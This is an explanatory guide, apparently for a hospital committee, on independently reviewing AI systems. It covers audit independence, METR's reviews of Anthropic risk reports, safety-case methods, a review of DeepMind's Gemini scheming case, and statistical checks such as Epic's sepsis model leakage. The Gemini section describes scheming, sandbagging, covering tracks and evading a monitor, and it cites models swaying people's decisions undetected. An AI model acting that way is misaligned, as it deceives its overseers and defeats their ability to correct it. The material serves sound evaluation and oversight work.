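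Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. She gives the example of an evaluator that accepts a narrow scope, tests controls it helped to design and issues a favourable report. An executive at another audit firm, A-LIGN, makes a similar case for rules in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026).

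Both firms have a commercial interest in this. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, and a rule requiring accreditation would favour firms that already have it. Her remedies therefore deserve more suspicion than her complaint. The accord is only two pages long, so anyone can check whether it defines independence. Her example also closely resembles what happened in Gujarat, where auditors who held certificates still filed false readings.

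The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from June, would go further by creating licensed "independent verification organizations". Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a frontier model would have to hire one at least twice a year. A federal centre would license only applicants that had demonstrated their independence from the AI industry. Licensed organisations would have to disclose their funding, and the centre would revoke the licence of any that lost its independence.

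The draft's rules on access are its strongest part. The developer must give the organisation timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. Any confidentiality terms it imposes must be narrow, and the audit report must describe any material limit on what the auditors could see. The report goes straight to the federal centre, so the developer cannot withhold it. However, the draft does not require anyone to publish individual reports, and it exempts them from freedom of information requests.

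But the developer would still choose its auditor from the licensed firms, and the word "retain" suggests that it would pay the fee. The centre could order an extra audit to reproduce earlier findings, much like a back-check, but the developer would again obtain it. Auditors would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for claims of death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, so losing the licence would be the main penalty for careless work. Gujarat's regulator could also strike auditors off, but that threat did little without back-checks.

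### What METR was allowed to see and say

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its Claude models. These reviews show what an outsider can achieve when the developer grants good access and sets the terms of that access.

METR has had unusually good access. For its October 2025 review, it received unredacted drafts and then obtained further non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. Both the company's report and the review went through several revisions as a result (METR, 2025). In March 2026, METR again worked from an unredacted report, this time on the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026).

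The most revealing review, in May, examined Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed it could. But the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as one who put it at zero.

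Five employees had at first given a higher answer. Anthropic asked those five to clarify what they meant, but did not ask the eleven whose answers suited its conclusion. One of the five never directly answered the question afterwards, and Anthropic counted that person as a no. METR (2026) called this a significant issue and found that the evidence did not adequately support the report's conclusion. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and months of public use also indicated this.

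METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the terms of this work in an appendix. A small METR team could discuss the confidential material with Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. METR sent Anthropic its list of disagreements in March and a draft review in April. A mutual confidentiality agreement let Anthropic review the text before publication, mainly to remove sensitive information, and let METR indicate where anything had been removed. Anthropic removed nothing, but it also held a general veto over publication, which METR wants to eliminate in future.

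A review this critical is good evidence that METR kept its own judgement. It is weaker evidence about the arrangement, because the public would never read a review that Anthropic had vetoed. But Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so people could at least have asked what had become of it. METR also published two versions of its review, one of the report it first received and one that took account of corrections it expected Anthropic to make. The second version no longer lists the miscount as a problem. METR sensibly recommends reading the first, because it shows what Anthropic had claimed before anyone checked.

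OpenAI had a similar say over METR's evaluation of GPT-5. Sato, a co-author of the evaluation, listed what the public version left out, including details of an assurance checklist and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. He wrote that the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions or tone. He also thought it reasonable for a developer to review a document like this, since METR had not intended it as formal oversight. A hospital or regulator that wants formal oversight should therefore ask for stronger terms.

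Technology can solve part of the access problem. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of a Google model by AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing. Both sides approved the testing code. AVERI's encrypted questions and Google's model then went into a secure computing environment, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. This kept Google from tuning the model to the questions and AVERI from copying the model. But AVERI gave its report to Google in confidence and nobody published a safety score, so Google still controlled what the public would learn.

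### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside reviewers often rely on people inside the developer to tell them what to ask for. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

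The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the way the company had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the messages and the policies. A company may legitimately dismiss people for mishandling secrets, but it may also use a secrecy policy to get rid of critics. In either case, OpenAI employees now have reason to hesitate before answering an evaluator's questions, and the evaluator may never learn what they held back.

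The House draft's whistleblower protection might not have helped. It would forbid retaliation against employees who report a violation of federal law to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or certain people at their own company, and it provides for reinstatement and double back pay. But it does not cover reports to outside evaluators, and a worrying test result is not necessarily a violation of any law.

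### What distance costs

Developers can reasonably object that they hold the knowledge, so a reviewer who stays at a distance will understand less. The Boeing case partly supports them, since the people who knew about the ten-second response worked for Boeing, and the FAA was unlikely to learn of it from the paperwork. METR discovered the miscounted answer only because Anthropic shared details of the survey. Excluding everyone with recent ties to the industry would also leave very few people able to review a frontier model.

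A reviewer can work closely with the developer without depending on it. Gujarat's auditors visited the same kinds of plants and took the same measurements under the old and new rules. The new rules changed who appointed them, paid them and checked their work. Boeing's representatives worked very closely with the company, but the simulator result still did not reach the FAA. The hospital should talk to the developer's engineers as much as it can and have them explain the tool and provide the files, but people with no stake in the sale should decide what the evidence means.

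An outside reviewer still has to ask for documents, and may not know that they exist. This is tolerable for the scan tool, because the hospital can test the tool on its own scans. It is more serious for a frontier model, and neither the accord nor METR's agreements have yet combined full access with full independence.

### Terms to settle and signs to watch for

A hospital has the most bargaining power before it buys the tool, so the chair should settle the terms then and put them in writing:

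1. The hospital chooses the outside reviewers. The developer can object to someone only by naming a conflict of interest.
2. The hospital pays them from its own budget. It fixes the fee in advance, at a level that covers the work, and the fee does not depend on the verdict.
3. Every team member declares any money, shares, joint research or job discussions involving the developer or its competitors. Nobody accepts work from the developer for a year after the verdict.
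4. The developer lists what it will supply and by when, including the tool itself, the test results for each scan and staff who can explain them. The report records anything it refuses.
5. The developer can correct factual errors in the draft and black out trade secrets, with each gap marked. It has no veto, and the hospital keeps the original draft.
6. Someone outside the team repeats a random sample of its work.
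7. The developer promises not to penalise employees for answering the reviewers' questions. The hospital names a person, with no role in the purchase, to whom anyone can report pressure.

A small hospital may not get all of this from a large company. If the developer insists on a veto, for example, the team should say so on the first page of its report and rely more on its own local test.

Once the work has started, the chair should watch for results that cluster just inside the limit, as the pollution readings did in Gujarat. If the claim allows 10 missed bleeds in 100 and five hospitals in a row report 9, somebody should recheck the scans. Another warning sign is rechecking only the unfavourable results, as Anthropic did with its survey. The chair should also ask questions when the developer describes a new function as a minor change to an old one, when the scope shrinks after a bad result,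 or when a criticism gets milder between drafts without new evidence. Any of these may have an innocent explanation, so the chair should ask for a written explanation and include it in the report.

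## Fixing the claim and testing the argument for it

Once the hospital and the developer have agreed terms, the developer hands over its file on the scan tool. In it, the developer will probably claim that the tool is safe. No test could prove that claim wrong, because it doesn't specify a harm, a limit or any conditions. The chair's first job is to replace it with a claim that a test could prove wrong.

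### From "safe" to a claim that someone can check

The hospital's draft claim is that version 3 of the tool will miss no more than 10 in every 100 bleeds in adults on its two scanners. This is a good start, but it leaves open what "the tool" includes, how long the claim holds and what the hospital will do based on it. Safety engineers in older industries expect a claim to cover such points. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) checked whether an argument about an AI model covered them, and their questions also apply to the scan tool.

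The harm needs the most thought. A missed bleed causes harm by delaying care, so the claim has to state how soon a radiologist will read the scans that the tool doesn't flag. The draft covers only missed bleeds, but false alarms could also cause harm by pushing another emergency down the queue. The hospital can write a second claim about false alarms or state that it has left them out.

The system's boundary matters because "the tool" could mean the neural network alone, or the network plus the software that reorders the queue and the phone that alerts a doctor. A developer may well have tested only the network, but a correctly scored scan doesn't help the patient if the phone is switched off.

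The operating conditions are the range of inputs, users and settings for which the developer claims the system works. Naming the two scanners isn't enough, because the aneurysm experiment showed that radiation dose and imaging method can change a tool's output. The radiographer can list the scanner settings that staff actually use, including at night.

A claim also needs an end date and a list of events that would end it sooner, such as a software update or a new scanner. Finally, it should name the decision it supports, because the same miss rate may be fine for one use of the tool and dangerous for another. The hospital's full claim might then read:

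> When version 3 of the tool runs at the supplied threshold and is connected to the scan queue and the on-call phone, it will raise an alert within five minutes for at least 90 in every 100 brain bleeds. This claim covers adults scanned on the hospital's two CT scanners with the settings listed. It holds for 12 months, or until anyone changes the software, threshold, scanners or settings. It supports using the tool to reorder the queue while radiologists still read every unflagged scan within an hour. It does not cover false alarms.

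The chair could write nearly all of this without knowing how a neural network works. An engineer could explain the threshold in a few minutes.

### Connecting the evidence to the claim

A safety case links claims to evidence through arguments, and engineers often draw it as a tree. Each argument gives the reason why the evidence, or a group of smaller claims, is enough to establish a larger claim. A simplified case for the scan tool looks like this:

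```
MAIN CLAIM: The tool will miss no more than 10 in 100 bleeds here.
 |
 ARGUMENT: It met this limit in a sound test, on scans like ours.
 |
 +-- CLAIM A: The tool met the limit in the developer's test.
 |     EVIDENCE: the result for each test scan
 |
 +-- CLAIM B: The test scans had correct labels.
 |     EVIDENCE: separate readings by two radiologists
 |
 +-- CLAIM C: The developer tested the version it is selling.
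 |     EVIDENCE: release records
 |
 +-- CLAIM D: The hospital's scans resemble the test scans.
 |     EVIDENCE: scanner models and settings at both places
 |
 +-- SIDE CLAIM: Nothing else could make the tool do worse here.
       EVIDENCE: none yet
```

The side claim comes from a stricter version of this method, which *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposed partly because older safety cases were struggling with machine learning. In this version, each step should be deductive, meaning that if all the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be true as well. This usually requires a side claim that the list of smaller claims is complete. If nobody has evidence for the side claim yet, the paper suggests writing it down anyway as a reminder of the gap.

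A committee can apply this test without formal logic. It assumes that claims A to D are all true, then asks whether the tool could still miss too many bleeds at this hospital. It could, for example, if the network were sound but the alerts often failed to reach the phone. The developer's case would then need another claim, that alerts reliably reach the phone, with evidence to support it.

Bloomfield and Rushby also ask whether a piece of evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. They discuss a result-checking program that engineers had validated only against the previous version of a system. If the requirements have since changed, the old validation does not cover the changed parts. A test of version 2 of the scan tool has the same weakness as evidence about version 3 if the developer retrained the network in between.

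One way to express this is a formula by the philosophers Kemeny and Oppenheim. Let *p* be the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and *q* the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The weight of the evidence is

$$\frac{p - q}{p + q}$$

Suppose the developer supplies a favorable letter from another hospital. The chance of getting such a letter might be 90% if the tool works as claimed and 80% if it doesn't, because few hospitals count the bleeds that a tool misses. The letter's weight is then (0.9 − 0.8) / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 0.06. A local test that a good tool would pass 90% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time has a weight of 0.8. These probabilities are invented, and Bloomfield and Rushby generally advise against putting numbers on such probabilities. Rating them "low", "medium" or "high" is enough to show that the letter adds very little.

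Small doubts also add up. If the smaller claims are independent and the step from them to the main claim is deductive, confidence in the main claim is the product of the confidence in each smaller one. With five claims at 95% confidence each, confidence in the main claim is about 77%. This calculation is more useful for finding the weakest claim than for producing a final score. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study of 12 methods for calculating confidence in a safety case, which found that every method could give implausible results.

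### Defeaters and counter-cases

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, or a step in the argument for it, may be false. A rebutting defeater is evidence against the claim itself. If a neighbouring hospital with the same scanners found that the tool missed 20 bleeds in 100, that would rebut the main claim. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for the claim without showing that the claim is false, as when the developer's test included no scans from one of the hospital's two scanners. More testing might fix the gap in scanner coverage, but the neighbouring hospital's result would probably require a different threshold, a weaker claim or a different tool.

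Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) advise developers to record each defeater and how they resolved it, partly to help reviewers. The team can show that the defeater is mistaken or change something so that it no longer applies. If neither works, someone has to accept the remaining doubt as a risk. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) uses the example of a claim that monitoring will detect every new kind of cyber attack within a day. If doubts about the speed of detection remain, anyone who accepts the case also accepts that risk. Assurance 2.0 allows some doubt, provided the team knows about each doubt and has deliberately decided what to do about it.

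Committees may not know where to start looking for defeaters. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) sorts defeaters from published safety cases into types. Committees could use the taxonomy as a prompt, though it had not yet been tested with users. AI tools can also suggest defeaters, but the committee then has to assess the tools as well.

A counter-case argues that the main claim is false. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving this job to a different team, whose members may think of objections that the original team would not. They need only one strong objection to succeed. But a completely separate team may spend its time on objections that have little to do with the real argument.

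For the scan tool, the radiographer and the night-shift radiologist could argue that the tool will miss more than 10 bleeds in 100 on scans taken at night. They would look for settings that only the night staff use and for patients who move during the scan. Even if they can't prove their case, they may find that the developer never tested such scans.

### How six reviewers examined a Gemini safety case

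Barrett and colleagues tried these methods on Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a top human and basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and where it is running. DeepMind then used tests to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

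Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They worked in this order:

1. They studied safety cases and Assurance 2.0.
2. Each of them read DeepMind's paper alone and wrote down any doubts.
3. They examined its purpose and scope, then checked its structure and logic.
4. They drew up a model of the system that DeepMind was claiming to be safe.
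5. They brainstormed ways in which the model could cause severe harm and developed four of them.
6. They weighed the test results and looked for facts that contradicted DeepMind's assumptions.
7. They wrote three counter-cases.

The main claim was that an AI model in a given deployment "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but DeepMind's paper did not define severe harm. In another document, DeepMind described it as harm to humanity on a significant scale and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers therefore had to choose their own threshold, which was losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

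The deployment was just as unclear. DeepMind wrote that the case covered "internal deployment", which could mean use by DeepMind's researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Some of those employees maintain Android, Chrome and Search, so a harmful change could reach billions of people. DeepMind did not specify who would use the model, for what tasks or under whose supervision.

"AI model" was ambiguous too. The reviewers described a deployed system as having 11 components, including memory, tools, monitors and the people who approve its work. DeepMind's tests covered only one, the language model. DeepMind also expected its conclusion to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months, although it would spend that time trying to improve the planning and awareness that could make the conclusion false.

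The main claim was also broader than the surrounding text, covering severe harm of any kind from a misaligned model when the text mostly discussed severe harm through scheming. It was also more certain than the abstract, using "could not" where the abstract described the model as "almost certainly incapable". The reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen the broad wording on purpose because it expected human oversight to prevent severe harm in any case.

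Oversight was therefore crucial to DeepMind's argument, which included the premise that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind listed "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence for this premise. The reviewers found no formal threat modelling or worked examples, only a short paragraph arguing that companies had so far managed to stop all but the most skilled saboteurs.

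They then looked for counter-examples. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million when faulty code it had installed sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Neither disaster required stealth, because in each case somebody with the right access made one bad change and the usual checks failed to stop it.

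The CrowdStrike incident is a counterexample to the premise as DeepMind worded it. Knight Capital is a weaker example than the reviewers suggest, because its loss was below their threshold of $1 billion. Both incidents were accidents, so DeepMind could reply that it meant deliberate sabotage, and that a saboteur has to get past people who are watching for it. But DeepMind would then have to narrow its claim, and it would still need evidence that a harmful change disguised as a routine one would not get through.

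The reviewers found the test results somewhat more convincing. They found moderate support for the narrow claim that Gemini did not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the broad claim that it lacked the stealth that would matter in real use. They rated the narrow and broad claims about situational awareness the same way.

The gap came mostly from what the tests measured. DeepMind used 11 tests of situational awareness, but nine were versions of one problem, in which the model had to realise that it needed to edit a configuration file, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. A model might also fail because it is bad at using software tools or because it is sandbagging (deliberately doing worse than it can). Only two of the five stealth tests gave DeepMind's claim much support. In one, the model had to cover its tracks, and in the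 other it had to evade a monitor.

One counter-case was that tests of this kind could not justify such a strong conclusion. Another was against relying on human oversight, partly because DeepMind itself had found that models could sway people's decisions undetected 35 to 56% of the time. The last, which an auditor with no training in machine learning could have made, was that DeepMind had tested a product but offered no evidence about its processes, such as how it controls changes to a model after testing.

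### Which steps needed technical knowledge

Much of the review was careful reading. The table gives a judgement, based on what the reviewers found, about who could have done each part.

| Part of the review | What a non-specialist could do | What needed technical knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, scope and expiry | Nearly all of it, including noticing that "severe harm" had no definition | Knowing which planned improvements could end the claim early |
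| Wording and logic | Compare the main claim with the text, and ask whether the steps are enough | Judging whether a model really needs both abilities to do harm |
| Evidence for the premises | Notice that the promised threat modelling was missing | Judging what the cited research on situational awareness shows |
| Model of the system | List the users, permissions and people who can stop it | Describing the memory, tools and monitors |
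| Routes to harm and counter-examples | Look for human errors and past accidents | Working out how a model might weaken security software |
| Test results | Ask how many tests are really different | Nearly everything else |
| Counter-cases | Challenge the oversight and the company's processes | Challenge the tests |

Nobody has tried this division of labour on the Gemini case. All six reviewers had strong scientific and technical backgrounds, although some had never worked on a safety case. The reviewers report that those with more experience of AI, testing and safety assurance spotted more problems on first reading. A non-specialist can ask how many of the 11 tests are different, but would probably need an engineer to see that nine of them were much the same.

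Timing matters as well as knowledge. Barrett and colleagues found many of the main problems in their first reading, once they had combined their notes. With closer contact, they write, they could have rejected the case then and asked for the missing information. A hospital that has not yet bought a tool can do this. If the developer's claim doesn't specify any scanners, the chair should send it back before paying a statistician to study the results.

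### How far to trust the review

The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, which explained its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. They did not see a hazard log or a description of DeepMind's oversight, if either existed. DeepMind may therefore have done some of the work the reviewers found missing but not published it.

DeepMind may also have meant the case mainly as research. The information sheet for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites it, but a later DeepMind document describes this approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case in deciding to deploy the model, but they held it to the standard for a deployment decision. That is harsh if nobody relied on the case to make such a decision. The reviewers praised DeepMind for setting out its argument clearly and for publishing its tests. DeepMind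 had already raised ten of the 20 defeaters in their detailed list, though it hadn't resolved them.

Nobody planted known errors for the review team to find or asked a second team to repeat the work, so the number of false alarms and missed problems is unknown. The reviewers judged their method successful, but one of them, Bloomfield, co-wrote *Assurance 2.0*. Readers can still check many of the findings themselves, for example by looking in DeepMind's paper for a definition of severe harm.

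### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

A more basic objection to safety cases is that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that it is. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson of MIT studied safety cases after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and argued against relying on them in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Summarising her reasons later on an engineers' mailing list (Leveson 2014, *NYTimes*), she argued that confirmation bias affects reviewers as well as writers, and that no regulator can be an expert in every kind of argument a company might choose.

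She described a European regulator who accepted companies' risk calculations because their systems had become too complex for his staff to understand. She asked how the staff could tell whether the results were even reasonable, and he had no answer. Reviews also take many people. By her account, Norway had about 100 inspectors and auditors for 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500.

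Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases but consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. The best-known example is the RAF's Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to a summary from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*.

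*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, was scathing about the aircraft's safety case. The case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to an extract in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. In his speech about the inquiry, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) added that the crews and engineers at the aircraft's base had no part in writing the case and that few of them knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation, when 40 per cent of the risks, including the fatal one, were still open or poorly controlled.

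The Nimrod accident supports Leveson's objection, since people believed the aircraft was safe before they wrote the paperwork. But the inquiry also concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss, so the accident doesn't show that safety cases are useless. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the passage. A reviewer with no training in aircraft engineering could have asked why anybody was signing a document with so many risks unresolved.

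Leveson prefers detailed rules based on past experience and credits them for civil aviation's good record. But machine learning offers much less experience to base rules on. In the same discussion, Andrew Rae, a safety researcher at the University of York, pointed out that somebody still has to decide whether a rule suits a particular system. He also doubted that any industry, except possibly rail, was using safety cases properly and consistently.

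Most of the proposed remedies make someone deliberately look for danger. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", keep them short, and have the people who use and maintain the equipment help write them. A risk case would argue that the operator has the risks under control, instead of declaring the system safe. Bloomfield and Rushby added counter-cases and records of defeaters. Barrett and colleagues followed Leveson's own suggestion and began by trying to show that the system was unsafe. They also recommend that reviewers work out the routes to harm before reading the developer's analysis, so that the analysis doesn't limit which routes they consider.

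Haddon-Cave also wanted the armed services and their regulator to write these documents themselves rather than leave them to industry. He was objecting to manufacturers and consultants who had little to do with flying or maintaining the aircraft, so his advice is compatible with using outside reviewers. The hospital can do both by writing its own risk case, with help from the night shift, and having outsiders look for flaws in it.

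There is little evidence that these remedies work. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) still describes practice as mixed, 16 years after the Nimrod inquiry. In 2014, Rae suggested experiments to find out which errors reviewers miss, whether an explicit argument helps them find weaknesses, and how easily priming leads them to believe that a system is safe. The Gemini review was not designed to answer any of these questions.

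The hospital can adopt the less demanding remedies anyway. Before anyone opens the developer's argument, each member of the team should spend an hour alone writing down how the tool might harm a patient. The chair can combine the lists, assign two members to argue against the developer's case, and keep a log that names a person responsible for each defeater. The team should list any unresolved defeaters on the first page of its report, where the managers will see them before they sign.

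## Checking the test results and the data

Suppose the developer has accepted the hospital's wording of the claim, and the developer's main evidence is the line "Sensitivity 95% (285 of 300 bleeds)". The chair can't retrain the network, but can check much of the support for that figure with a calculator and a few requests for documents. The statistician's full analysis can wait until the file has passed these checks.

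| Question for the developer | Where the answer should be | A bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many real cases were in the test, and what range of true values fits the result? | Test report, with counts | A percentage without counts |
| What share of alarms will be real at this hospital? | Test report, plus the hospital's own records | A share from a test set in which half the scans showed bleeds |
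| How many trials passed without a failure, and did anything change along the way? | Test log | "It has never failed" |
| Did any patient appear in both the training and test data? Was every input available at the moment of prediction? | Record of how the developer split the data; list of inputs with their times | "We split the scans at random" |
| What are the results for each scanner, age group and sex? | Result for each test scan | An overall figure only |
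| Where did the test cases come from, and which ones did you leave out? | Description of the data; list of exclusions | "A diverse and representative data set" |
| When did you choose the threshold, the measure and the definition of a case? | Test plan with a date | A plan written after the results came in |

### How many cases are behind a percentage

If the developer had happened to collect a different 300 bleeds, the tool might have found 280 of them, or 290. Statisticians describe this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 repeated tests. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* cases, a rough version is

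$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 285 of 300, the square root is about 0.0126, which gives a range of 92.5% to 97.5%. The rough formula works badly for small samples and for results near 0% or 100%, so statisticians often prefer a refinement called the Wilson interval, which here gives about 92% to 97%. Free online calculators can compute it.

The hospital's claim is that the tool will flag at least 90% of bleeds, so the lower end of the interval matters most. The same 95% can be strong or weak evidence for that claim:

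| Bleeds found | 95% interval | Does it support "at least 90%"? |
|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 76% to 99% | No |
| 95 of 100 | 89% to 98% | Not quite |
| 285 of 300 | 92% to 97% | Yes |

Sensitivity is measured only on the scans that show bleeds, so a developer that tested its tool on 10,000 scans, 20 of which showed bleeds, has measured sensitivity on 20 cases. Several scans of the same patient also provide less information than the same number of scans of different patients, so the chair should ask how many scans showed bleeds and how many patients those scans came from.

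The interval accounts only for luck in which cases the developer collected. It would be just as narrow if the radiologists had labelled the scans wrongly or if all the scans came from a machine the hospital doesn't own.

### How many alarms are real

Staff on the night shift will judge the tool by its alarms. Statisticians call the share of alarms that are real the positive predictive value. As in the training exercise on the tool's flags, it falls when the condition is rarer (has a lower prevalence):

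$$\frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{prevalence})}$$

If 1% of a hospital's scans show a bleed, 10,000 scans will include 100 with bleeds. A tool with 95% sensitivity will flag 95 of those 100. If its specificity is 90%, it will also flag 990 of the 9,900 scans without bleeds. Only 95 of its 1,085 alarms, or about 9%, will be real.

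Developers often add extra scans with bleeds to a test set to get a better estimate of sensitivity, which is fine. If half the scans show bleeds, about 90% of this tool's alarms will be real. A brochure could accurately quote that 90%, but the figure depends on how common bleeds are, so the chair should take the prevalence from the hospital's own records and recalculate it.

### What zero failures can prove

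Suppose the developer sends 1,000 test alerts to the on-call phone and all of them arrive. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that the result hasn't reasonably ruled out. This is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

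A system that loses no alerts in 1,000 trials could still lose about 0.3% of them in use. For a hospital that gets 20 alerts a day, or 7,300 a year, that would be about 22 lost alerts a year.

The rule also shows when testing can't be enough. Showing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, the sort of target aviation sets for its worst failures, would take about three billion hours without a failure. A thousand copies running day and night would need about 340 years to accumulate that many hours. A developer that claims such a rate must be relying on something besides test results, and the chair should ask what it is.

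Running the same ten scans a hundred times is not 1,000 independent trials. The count must also restart after a repair, because the earlier trials tested a different system. If the developer leaves one failure in the count, the 3 in the rule of three becomes about 4.7.

### When answers leak into the test

Leakage means that a model gets information during training or testing that gives it an advantage it won't have in use. The most common form is overlap between the training and test sets. Suppose that 90 of the 300 bleeds in the test set came from patients whose other scans were in the training set, and that the tool finds all 90 of these and 195 of the remaining 210. Its sensitivity on new patients is then 93%, with an interval of about 89% to 96%, and the test no longer supports the claim.

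A developer can easily train and test a system on the same patients by accident. Patients with a bleed usually have several scans, and a program that splits the scans at random will put some of these patients in both the training and test sets. The developer should split by patient and, better still, test on scans from later dates or other hospitals. If the developer supplies coded patient numbers for both sets, anyone who can use a spreadsheet can check that no patient appears in both.

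Leakage can also come from an input that gives away the answer. Checking for this takes more knowledge of how a hospital works than of machine learning, as the history of one widely used product shows.

### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if treatment starts early. More than half of American hospitals use records software from Epic Systems. In 2018 Epic released a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of developing sepsis, and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Google's breast-screening system scored 0.98 on this ranking measure, and tossing a coin would score 0.5.

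In 2021 a team that included Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh published an outside test of a sepsis prediction model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives the AUC as 0.63. The model raised an alert for almost one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients went on to have sepsis. It also missed two-thirds of all the patients who had sepsis.

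The gap came largely from how each side defined sepsis. Epic identified it from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and timed its onset by when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one American health authorities use, and excluded scores generated after a clinician had acted. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition wasn't one that mattered to patients.

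Epic replied that the team had picked a low threshold, suited to staff who want to flag more patients, and that each hospital must tune its own (Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). The low threshold could explain some of the false alarms but not the AUC of 0.63, because AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. A higher threshold would also have missed more cases than the two-thirds the model already missed. Epic's better argument was that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. But the model raised alerts in about 7,000 stays, so a hospital would have had to check roughly 38 patients for each one it helped, which some hospitals might reasonably accept.

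A later study explained more of the gap. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes how researchers took the scores the model had already given 77,000 adults and varied the cut-off time. With scores from the whole stay, the model ranked septic patients above others 87% of the time. This fell to 62% with only the scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% with only those from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the scores reflected the doctors' own suspicions, as shown in their orders. A nurse with no training in statistics could have raised this possibility after seeing antibiotics on the list of inputs.

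Other hospitals also found low scores like the 0.63, though results varied a lot. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can tune on their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits at four American health systems. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, this time as good as Epic's own figure of 0.83 to 0.86. The old version's AUC on the same patients was 0.65 to 0.84. When the team counted only scores from before the first sign that a doctor suspected sepsis, the new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90, so most of the earlier leakage seems to be gone.

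False alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. A reader can check these figures with the formula for real alarms. In Michigan, catching 60% of cases with a specificity of 83% and a prevalence of 4.1% gives 13%, which matches the published figure. If a developer's figure doesn't match the calculation, the chair should ask why. The cause may be rounding, or the developer may have counted different patients in different columns.

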